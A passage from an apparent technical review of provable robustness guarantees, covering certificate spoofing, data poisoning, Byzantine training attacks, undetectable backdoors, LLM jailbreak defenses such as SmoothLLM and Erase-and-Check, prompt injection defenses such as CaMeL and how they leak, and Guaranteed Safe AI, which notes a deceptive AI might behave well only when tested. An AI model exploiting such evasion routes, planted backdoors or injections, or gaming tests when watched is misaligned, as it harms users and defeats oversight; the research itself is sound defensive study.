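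Cullen and colleagues recommend that operators keep certificates secret. Operators should also withhold the class probabilities, because anyone who knows those and the noise level can calculate the certified radius. This advice makes sense when outsiders can only query the system, but it doesn't hinder the attacker in the usual threat model, who has the weights and can calculate the certificates directly. The attackers whom Gilmer and colleagues describe seldom need to be subtle, so smaller changes are of little use to them.

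Another way to exploit certification is to prevent it. A system that issues certificates while in use needs a plan for inputs it can't certify. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, describe a system that then abstains and passes the input to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. If a is the share of inputs on which it abstains, the average cost per input is:

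> total cost = cost of model + a × cost of fallback

Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that certifies its malware scans and sends doubtful apps to human reviewers. Suppose a model takes 0.01 seconds per input and a reviewer takes 10. If the model abstains on 5% of inputs, the average time is 0.51 seconds. If an attacker raises the abstention rate to 90%, the average rises to 9.01 seconds, and a review team of the original size falls far behind.

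An attacker can plant a backdoor during training, with a trigger that makes the network hard to certify. In one test, the trigger was a small white square in the corner of a digit. The network could be certified on 95.6% of ordinary images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.04, but on only 10.5% of images with the square. Poisoning just 1% of the training data lowered the certified share by up to 95 percentage points.

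Networks trained for certification resisted the poisoned examples at some radii. At a radius of 0.05, they still certified 93.6% of images with the square, a drop of only about one percentage point. But accuracy on such images averaged 8.8% across the five radii tested, so many of those certificates must have been for wrong labels.

An attacker may be able to make a smoothed network abstain without access to its training. Vo and colleagues mostly failed to force a particular wrong label using perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 2, but the single smoothed network abstained on 84% of the images at a noise level of 0.5. If the fallback for abstentions is slow or expensive, causing them is a successful attack.

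### What a certificate proves about the input a system receives

In a 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues discuss spoofed certificates in general and conclude that a certificate provides no information for distinguishing clean inputs from attacked ones. A certificate measures a distance from the input the system received, even if someone altered that input beforehand. If the input is clean and the prediction is correct, this is a distance from a right answer to a wrong one. If the input has been attacked, it may be a distance from one wrong answer to another, or from a wrong answer back to the right one. Without true labels, the system can't tell these cases apart.

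Defenders of certification can reply that none of these attacks contradicts a certificate. The researchers behind the Shadow Attack, the ghost certificates and the 2024 attack all say so themselves. A certificate also rules out some attacks on the input a system receives. Suppose the system receives x′ and certifies it at radius r. Distance is the same in both directions, so if the original x was no further away than r, it lies inside the certified region:

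> if distance(x, x′) ≤ r, then f(x) = f(x′)

An attacker who stayed within the certified radius r may have altered the image but did not change the model's answer. The certificate is therefore useful only if the defender has some reason to believe that the attacker stayed within r. For photographs, where the radii are smaller than a change of one gray level, the defender seldom has such a reason.

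Even specialists sometimes overstate what a certificate proves. Lorenz and colleagues correctly write in their abstract that certificates show that certain manipulations could not have changed the outcome, but they later write that a certificate can guarantee that nobody manipulated the input. A spoofed certificate is a counterexample to the later claim. If specialists can write this, it is more plausible that ordinary users will also misunderstand certificates, as the position paper warns.

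A certificate would be more useful if its radius measured changes that take the attacker money or effort to make. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that an imperfect malware detector can still be worthwhile if it relies on features that are expensive to alter. A certificate covering any change to, say, ten such features would set a minimum on the money or effort needed for a successful attack. An ℓ2 radius for pixels sets no such minimum, because changing a pixel takes neither.

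### Certificates for rotations and other changes

A verifier can in principle address rotations, or any other change that someone can define mathematically. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, the property is:

> for all angles θ from −10° to 10°, f(rotate(x, θ)) = f(x)

Researchers have worked on such proofs for years. The 2024 paper by Cullen and colleagues, for example, cites a 2020 method by Jeet Mohapatra and others for verifying networks against a family of "semantic" changes.

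A region defined by transformations such as rotation fits human judgment better than one defined by the size of pixel changes. Rotating a picture of a goldfinch can change many pixels, but the picture still shows a goldfinch. The region can therefore include large pixel changes without including pictures of other objects. The limits on rotation still have to be chosen carefully, because a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9.

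The certificate covers only the changes in its definition. A classifier may give an image the same label under every rotation of up to 10 degrees, yet change the label if someone also brightens the image slightly. The developer can add brightness to the property, but every addition enlarges the set of images the proof must cover. Tramèr and colleagues had a related problem when they trained digit classifiers, without certificates, against small rotations, shifts and pixel changes together. The classifiers became harder to keep accurate as the allowed pixel changes grew. The training made them agree with people more often on the redrawn digits, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

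The mathematical definition of a transformation may also differ from the physical change. A program rotates a stored image by blending old pixels into new ones, while a tilted camera takes a new picture with slightly different light and blur. The proof must allow for that difference to cover the new picture. Spoofing also remains possible, because a rotation certificate for an altered, misclassified image proves only that the wrong label is stable under rotation.

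These certificates are most useful for accidents, such as vibration tilting a camera by a few degrees, because an engineer can measure the tilt and set the limits accordingly. They protect less against an opponent who can choose a different kind of change. To stop the boxing pirates, a developer would have to define cropping, borders and filming from a screen in advance, and the pirates could then look for an alteration the developer had not included.

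## What happens when the attacker tampers with training?

Most certificates take the trained weights as given, regardless of who trained the model or on what data. But an attacker may control some of the training data, some of the computers that do the training, or the whole process.

### Poisoned data and smaller radii

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to damage the resulting model. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) describes such an attack on smoothed classifiers. The researchers made faint changes to the training images of one class and left the labels correct. They trained new classifiers on this data and certified unaltered test images of the same class. The table gives their results for ships in CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.25. Certified accuracy is the share of test images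 classified correctly with a certified radius above zero.

| Training method | Mean radius, clean data | Mean radius, poisoned data | Certified accuracy, clean data | Certified accuracy, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to training images | 0.52 | 0.06 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER, which trains for large radii | 0.59 | 0.38 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training | 0.50 | 0.27 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

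Across fifteen combinations of dataset, noise level and training method, the mean radius fell by 25% to 89%. In four of them, the drop was slightly smaller than the abstract's figure of more than 30%.

Poisoning did not make any certificate false, although Mehra and colleagues write that it makes the guarantees meaningless. With the first training method, the mean change that a standard attack needed to fool the classifier also fell, from 1.75 to 0.13. The poisoned classifier was less robust, as its small radii correctly indicated. A developer with clean test images could notice the problem before using the model.

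The attacker also had a lot of control in the main experiments, altering every training image of the class, about a tenth of the dataset. In a smaller test, the attacker altered 500 images, or 1% of the dataset, to weaken the certificate of a single test image. The mean certified radius for five such test images fell from 0.63 to 0.26.

An older poisoning attack, designed for ordinary training, reduced the accuracy of a network trained that way from 92.7% to 0.4% on ships. It reduced the accuracy of a network trained with noise only from 88.8% to 88.4%. Robust training therefore seemed to stop poisoning until someone designed an attack for it, as with the uncertified defenses described earlier.

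### A bound on the damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried to limit the harm from any poisoning attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. Their defender first discards unusual examples, such as those far from the center of their class, and then trains on the rest. If the attacker adds a poisoned examples for every clean one, then for any model θ:

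> loss on new data ≲ clean loss of θ + a × largest loss of θ on any example that passes the filter

Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so its total cannot exceed that of θ on the same data. Each poisoned example adds at most the largest loss in the formula to θ's total. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean examples alone is no larger than its total. The researchers then search for the θ that gives the smallest bound.

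The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The model's loss on clean training data is close to its loss on new data.
- Discarding unusual clean examples barely changes the model.
- The attacker can add examples, up to a known number, but cannot change existing ones.
- The loss function is convex, meaning that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. This excludes most neural networks.

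Steinhardt and colleagues call the bound approximate because of the first two assumptions. Computing it also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have, so they propose using it to assess a defense during design.

The researchers tested the bound on two easy image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish. With 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the bound limited the error rate to 7% on digits and 10% on dogs and fish, and none of the attacks they tried pushed the error rate above 4%. But this filter used the true center of each class, which a real defender has to estimate from data that includes the poison. When the filter used estimated centers, an attacker could shift them and get more harmful examples through, raising the error rate to 40% on digits and 22% on dogs and fish. The original bound was still true, but only for a filter that knew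 the true centers. With at most 5 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the researchers could still certify both tasks with the realistic filter.

### Getting past the filters

A year later, the same three researchers attacked a wider range of filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They tested five, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of every class. The filters stopped every existing attack the researchers tried. The new attacks placed the poisoned examples close together, so a filter that looks for isolated examples found nothing unusual. The researchers also proved that for common two-class linear models, an attack using only two distinct examples, repeated as needed, can have the same effect as a more varied one.

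| Task | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Spam detection (Enron emails) | 3% | 24% |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | 12% | 29% |
| Dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.7% | little change |

These results agree with the 2017 bound, which was low for the two image tasks at small amounts of poison. The 2017 work had already raised the error on film reviews to 23%, and explained that text has many irrelevant features where an attacker can hide changes. By defeating the filters, the new attacks disproved the informal assumption that harmful examples look unusual.

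The attacker in these tests knew the test data and the training procedure. When the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function, the attacks mostly still worked, but a filter that discards high-loss examples stopped more of the poison.

### Certificates that cover training

Later work treats training as part of the function to certify. For a training set D and an input x, the property becomes:

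> for every D′ that differs from D by at most k examples, the model trained on D′ gives the same answer at x

Randomized smoothing can be adapted to prove properties like this one. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, describes methods that add the noise to the training data and treat training plus one prediction as a single function.

Voting can also work without noise. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) cites an earlier defense, deep partition aggregation, that splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each. An inserted example goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose that 35 of 50 models vote for the winning class and 10 for the runner-up. Each inserted example can reduce the lead of 25 by at most 2, so no set of 12 insertions can change the answer. The method works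 with any kind of model, but each model trains on only a fiftieth of the data, which tends to reduce accuracy.

Several recent methods certify a single model instead. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies the idea behind bound propagation to training by tracking the range of weights that poisoned data could produce. It covers attackers who alter examples slightly and attackers who insert arbitrary ones. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) translates training into constraints for a solver and presents the first general method that is both sound and complete for standard training. An earlier method, for networks that classify parts of a graph, was exact only if the networks were infinitely wide.

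*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies how much poisoning it would take to change one prediction, such as a decision on a loan application. The exact amount is hard to compute even for a model as simple as a linear classifier (the problem is NP-complete), so the paper computes upper and lower bounds instead.

All these certificates need a limit, k, on what the attacker can change. For data from the open internet, a developer may have no good way to choose k. The proofs also assume that the developer trains the model honestly, on a computer that behaves as the analysis describes.

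### Dishonest participants in shared training

Large models often train on many machines. Each machine, called a worker, uses its own data to estimate the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss. A central server usually averages these estimates and updates the model. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that one dishonest worker can set the average to any value. Researchers call such workers Byzantine, a term for parts of a computer system that may fail in arbitrary ways.

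Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum to replace the average. With n workers, at most f of them dishonest, the server scores each estimate by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors. It then uses only the estimate with the lowest score.

Suppose four honest workers send estimates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a dishonest one sends −10. The average is −1.14, which moves the model the wrong way. Krum scores each estimate by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbors, which gives 0.02 for 1.0 and about 240 for −10. The server uses 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

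The proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, and the honest estimates to be independent and correct on average. They must also lie close together:

> η × typical error of an honest estimate < length of the true gradient

The factor η depends on n and f. For 51 workers, 12 of them dishonest, the paper's formula gives about 23.5, so an honest estimate's typical error must be below about 4% of the gradient's length. If this holds, Krum's choice points in roughly the right direction on average, whatever the dishonest workers send. Workers can reduce their errors by using more data for each estimate, but cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. The condition also gets harder to meet if the true gradient shrinks as training progresses.

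*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that honest workers' estimates vary enough for an attacker to hide among them. The dishonest workers sent values that differed only modestly from the honest average, but they did so in many parameters at once and in every round. The attack did not require access to the honest workers' data.

They compared Krum with two other rules. Trimmed mean discards extreme values for each parameter, and Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly and then a trimmed mean. With 20% of the workers dishonest, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as follows.

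| Rule | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

These must be proportional falls, because the network reached only 59.6% without an attack. All three defenses did worse than no defense. Krum did worst because it uses a single worker's estimate, and the dishonest estimates were close enough to the others to be selected. Averaging diluted the dishonest estimates, but it still fails against a worker who sends an extreme value.

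The same approach can plant a backdoor. With 24% of the workers dishonest, models trained under each of the three defenses gave the attacker's label to more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 images carrying the attacker's pattern. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 51.9% and 55.6%, which a developer training a new kind of model might not find suspicious.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) asked whether it was a tautology that defenses fail outside their assumptions. The result still matters if the assumptions are false in ordinary training, and later measurements suggest that they are. In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020), El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, two of whom had helped invent Krum, checked its condition during 400 training runs under attack. It never held in 394 of the runs, and in the other six, the conditions they checked held for at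 most 4 of 3,000 steps.

The theorem about Krum is therefore still true, but it didn't apply to these runs. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that in some such cases, dishonest workers can make Krum choose an estimate that points away from the true gradient.

### Repairs to the aggregation rules

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reduced the differences between honest workers by having each one send a running sum of its past estimates, with older ones counting for less. Random errors partly cancel in such a sum, while the true gradient accumulates as long as its direction changes slowly. This common training technique, called momentum, is usually applied by the server after it combines the estimates. Having the workers apply it instead added no overhead and reduced the accuracy lost to attacks by a factor of up to 11.

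*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) also uses momentum at the workers and limits how far any single estimate can shift the result. It criticizes research in this area for making "wildly disparate assumptions", which can hide unexpected causes of failure.

Later theory replaced Krum's all-or-nothing condition with guarantees that weaken gradually as honest estimates spread out. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves one for a slightly altered Krum that tolerates any dishonest minority. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), which considers workers with different kinds of data, gives another:

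> squared error of the result ≤ 6 × (1 + f / (n − 2f)) × variance of the honest estimates

With 51 workers, the multiplier is about 8.7 if 12 are dishonest but 156 if 25 are. This bound holds however far apart the honest estimates are, but it is useful only if they are fairly close. Momentum helps when the differences are random, but it cannot remove lasting ones, such as those between hospitals with different patients, and an attacker can hide within those too.

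Another reviewer pointed to DRACO, a 2018 defense that avoids the problem by having several workers repeat the same calculations. It makes no assumption about what dishonest workers send. But the repetition takes extra computation, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that it may be impossible when workers cannot share their data for privacy or legal reasons.

### A dishonest trainer

None of these defenses helps if the person who trains the model is the attacker. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues studied this case in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier and then tests the result. They proved two theorems, which differ in what the customer can examine.

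A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any model from a customer who can only run it on inputs. The trainer uses a digital signature, a cryptographic code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. To find an input that reveals the backdoor, the customer would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can do. Ordinary testing would therefore miss the backdoor, however many inputs the customer tried.

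The second theorem covers a customer who also has the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain algorithms that learn from random features, which are randomly chosen functions of the input. The trainer can use the required algorithm and data, tamper only with the random numbers, and produce a model that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. That conclusion is too broad when customers can examine the weights, because the second theorem doesn't cover ordinary deep networks. A customer who reads the code of a model from the first theorem might notice the part that checks signatures. The theorems show that such backdoors are possible, but they don't show that anyone has used one.

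The second theorem still limits what efficient verifiers can certify. Suppose a model has an undetectable backdoor triggered by a small change to the input. A sound verifier cannot certify a region in which the trigger changes the answer. If an efficient verifier could reliably certify the same regions for an honest version of the model, anyone could tell the two apart by running it, which would contradict the theorem. So no efficient verifier can reliably certify even the honest version of such a model.

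Customers may still be able to disable a backdoor they cannot find. If they smooth the model themselves, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier whatever the original model contains, so a trigger smaller than the certified radius cannot change a certified answer, though a larger one might. In 2024, Goldwasser and three coauthors showed that defenders can sometimes remove backdoors without detecting them, but their proofs require the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a nearly linear one.

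Customers can also ask for evidence about the training itself, since the theorems limit what an audit of the finished model can show. A record of the data and the algorithm would not rule out the second kind of backdoor, because both can be exactly as promised. The customer would also need proof that the random numbers were chosen fairly.

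## Do guarantees for language models hold for the attacks people use?

Because users can type any prompt, a provable guarantee against jailbreaks has to assume something about the form of the attack. Two defenses from 2023 came with theorems that assume the attacker writes a harmful request and then adds text that makes the model comply.

This was a reasonable starting point because researchers had recently shown that a program could find such additions. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses a model's gradients to build a suffix that usually looks like gibberish.

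### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to prompts. The defense makes N copies of a prompt, changes a few random characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A separate program checks whether each reply is jailbroken. If more than half are, the defense returns one of those replies. Otherwise it returns a safe one.

The theorem assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change and succeeds whenever fewer do. Let α be the probability that a random copy has at least k changed characters in its suffix. The defense succeeds if at least half of the copies are safe:

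> chance of success = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, of which the last 100 are the suffix, and the defense changes 10% of the characters in each copy. Each copy then has 24 changes, about 10 of them in the suffix. If six changes defeat the attack, α is about 0.98 and a vote among ten copies is almost certain to be safe. If defeating it takes 25, no copy has enough changes and the theorem gives no protection.

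Robey and colleagues call k-instability a simplifying assumption, but they had evidence that GCG suffixes are fragile. GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna and 51% of the time against Llama 2, and SmoothLLM reduced both figures to below 1%. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request until it works. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. The theorem doesn't cover rewording, so the PAIR results are empirical and carry no guarantee.

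SmoothLLM's theorem, unlike the smoothing theorem for images, depends on how a particular model responds to a particular suffix, which nobody can check before the suffix exists.

### Erase-and-Check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, assume nothing about how the model reacts. Their defense, Erase-and-Check, uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. It deletes the last token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word), then the last two, and so on up to a limit of d. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. For a harmful request P and any suffix s of at most d tokens:

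> detection rate of Erase-and-Check on P + s ≥ detection rate of the filter on P

If d is 20 and the attacker adds 12 tokens, one of the shortened versions is missing exactly those 12 tokens, so the filter checks the original request. Even an attacker who knows everything about the defense therefore gains nothing by choosing a different suffix of that length.

The certified detection rate is thus the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. A filter based on Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 requests from a standard collection. One based on DistilBERT, a smaller model, detected all 120 requests in its test after training on others from the same collection. These results don't show how well the filters would recognize other kinds of harmful requests.

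Checking more shortened versions makes it more likely that a filter will reject a harmless prompt by mistake, but both filters accepted about 97% or more of harmless prompts in the suffix tests. Kumar and colleagues also extend the theorem to text inserted in the middle of a request and to single tokens scattered through it. Checking for scattered tokens is slow because the defense must try deleting every combination of tokens. With the DistilBERT filter, checking a prompt took 0.32 seconds for up to two scattered tokens and 28.11 seconds for up to six.

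All these versions require the original request to remain word for word once the added tokens are removed, so the theorem does not cover an attacker who rewrites the request.

### A failure probability instead of a threshold

Two years later, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really are k-unstable. They changed more and more characters in GCG and PAIR attacks on small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate fell quickly at first but leveled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with randomly chosen characters replaced, they fitted this curve:

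> success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

On this curve, about 1.3% of attacks still succeed no matter how many characters change. The success rate of PAIR attacks generally fell more slowly and leveled off at a higher value. Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute this to PAIR attacks' reliance on meaning instead of an exact string of characters.

The original assumption is only partly conservative, although they describe it as overly conservative. It gives the defense no credit for copies with fewer than k changes, some of which are safe. But it also treats every copy with k or more changes as safe, which overstates the protection.

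Their own certificate assumes that when at least k characters of the suffix change, the jailbreak still succeeds with a probability of at most ε. The bound on α becomes:

> α ≥ (1 − ε) × probability that at least k characters of the suffix change

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, an organization accepts an ε of 0.05, for which the fitted curve gives a k of 6. With the 240-character prompt from the earlier example, α is at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies to reach a 95% chance of success, but by their formula two copies would give more than 99%.

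That figure is too optimistic to rely on because the theorem requires ε to hold for each individual suffix, while the curve measures an average over many attacks. Suppose one suffix in twenty still works after any change, while the other nineteen always stop working. The average success rate is 5%, which seems to justify an ε of 0.05, but the vote fails on that one suffix every time. Extra copies help only if the failures are spread across all the suffixes.

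The new certificate still assumes that the attack is a suffix and that the attacker doesn't adapt it to the defense. Developers also must remeasure ε for each combination of model, attack and type of change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only models with 7 billion parameters and acknowledge that the curves may not apply to other models. An attacker can look for suffixes that survive more changes, and an ε measured on older attacks gives no information about those.

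### Jailbreaks written in ordinary language

Many of the jailbreaks that people share online are fluent text, such as a role-play or a hypothetical scenario, with no strange suffix. The harmful intent lies in the meaning of the whole prompt. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defenses, including SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, against 100 such prompts in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They took the prompts from more than 40 public sources and added some of their own. The targets were six models with downloadable weights and 14 to 35 billion parameters. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

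| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% |

On average, neither defense made a clear difference. Pratap and colleagues ran Erase-and-Check at three depths, deleting up to 10%, 30% or 50% (about 198 tokens) of each prompt, and the mean success rate was 13.16% at every depth.

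These results don't contradict either theorem, because the prompts did not meet the premises. Changing a few letters in a story leaves its meaning intact, so the attack is not k-unstable for any k that SmoothLLM could reach. Deleting the end of the story doesn't uncover a plain harmful request, because the prompt never contained one followed by a suffix. Both points follow from the form of the prompts, without an experiment. The experiment provides weaker evidence that the defenses also gave little protection in practice.

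Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defense, so a defense could not improve their results. Phi-4 and Granite accounted for all 80 successful attacks without a defense and for 87 of the 91 under SmoothLLM. The difference between 80 and 91 in 600 attempts is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The increase on Phi-4, from 24% to 38%, is more striking. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typos disturb the surface features that trigger a refusal while leaving the request readable. The majority vote could also contribute, since a prompt that succeeds on 70% of copies will jailbreak a majority of ten copies about 85% of the time. But the increase has a p-value of about 0.03, and the study compares 30 pairs of models and defenses without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so chance alone could well produce one result this strong. The finding that SmoothLLM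 can make a model less safe needs to be replicated with more prompts.

Some of the Erase-and-Check figures are also odd. This defense only decides whether to block a prompt, so it should not make a model easier to attack. Yet the measured attack success rate rose on three models, and the increase on DeepSeek-r1, from 0% to 11%, is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause may be how the researchers ran or scored the defense.

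An automated judge labeled the replies, although three people checked a subset. Pratap and colleagues also didn't run suffix attacks on the same models, so the study doesn't show that the defenses, as configured, would have worked when their assumptions held. But the attacker was weak, because nobody had adapted the prompts to either defense, unlike in the attacks described earlier on defenses without proofs.

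### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Some developers try to limit what an attack can achieve instead of the form it can take. This works best against prompt injection, where the user is trusted and only outside text is suspect, so the system can treat the two differently. It does not protect against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

The leading example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two language models. One model receives the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes a short program that lays out every step of the task. The other model reads emails, web pages and documents, but it can't use tools and only returns values such as a date or a summary. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program.

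Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The program fetches the notes, has the second model summarize them, and sends one email. An instruction hidden in the notes may distort the summary, but it can't make the agent send a second email, because the program sends only one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The property holds however persuasive the hidden instruction is, so fluent text is no better than gibberish at breaking it.

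A fixed plan does not protect the values that pass through it. If the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, an attacker could replace that address. CaMeL therefore attaches a tag to each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension to CaMeL, the tag records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy.

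CaMeL has assumptions too, but most of them concern software rather than a model's reactions. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, lists seven for agents that fix a plan before they read any untrusted text:

- A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model cannot skip or change a step.
- The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through a monitor that checks each request.
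- Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed it to be read.
- The attacker cannot see any effect of a refused request.
- The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
- Starting a new session erases everything the model kept from untrusted text.
- The attacker cannot write to any source that the system treats as trusted.

Engineers can check these assumptions by examining the system, but ordinary features can violate them. For example, a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is not a trusted source, and an agent that keeps its memory between sessions may still hold an attacker's text from an earlier session.

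Dongol used a proof assistant to analyze small models of agents, including one with two language models and tags like CaMeL's. That agent leaked nothing beyond what its plan already disclosed, whatever the attacker wrote. It did leak if the attacker could see refused requests, or if the plan chose its next step based on a tagged answer. The proofs cover a simplified design, not CaMeL's actual code. They also cover only leaks, so they don't rule out an injection that makes the agent do harm without revealing anything.

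Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tags catch every leak, and they give two examples in which the tags fail. In the first, a secret determines which branch of a program runs, and CaMeL updates the tags only for that branch. A variable that the other branch would have changed can then reveal the secret while still being tagged as public. In the second, CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that the tags don't cover. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

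Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL whose interpreter has a machine-checked proof. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs on a set of banking tasks. Their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on data. One agent read a database containing a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent included a summary of the data in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and sent private data to an outsider. This happened even though each agent followed its own plan. On a larger benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent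 separately. The 0.2% rate would look excellent in an ordinary test, but it still means the guarantee failed for the system as a whole. The rate fell to 0.0% when the agents passed instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes a program with many branches to cover whatever might appear. An attacker can't add a branch but can use a fake button to steer the agent into the wrong one. Policies on data help less because the same click might close a window or open a malicious site. The design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

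Lost usefulness may be the biggest limitation of such systems. In a small test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), newly written injections succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense and 2.5% with CaMeL, the lowest rate of any defense tested. But CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which has no comparable guarantee, let 7.5% of the attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks.

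## What do proposals for provably safe AI assume?

CaMeL can guarantee which steps an agent takes, but not that they are harmless. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a general framework for guarantees about harm itself. Their coauthors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, partly because a deceptive system might recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then.

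The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what the AI's actions would cause. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the AI meets the specification within the model:

> in the world model, chance that the AI violates the specification ≤ agreed limit

One of their examples is a service that makes DNA to order. The specification requires the service to reject any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or a toxin. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the verifier shows that the risk from a requested sequence is below the limit. If the world model leaves out one way in which a molecule can cause disease, a sequence may be dangerous even though the proof is valid.

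The verifier can examine the whole AI system in advance or check each output before it takes effect. A verifier that checks each output is often called a gatekeeper, and it can treat the AI as a black box.

### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
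|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges rely on intuition | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, compared with models people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few simple properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
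| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with learned components for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using internal states too |
| 6 | – | Handwritten and comprehensive | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
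| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

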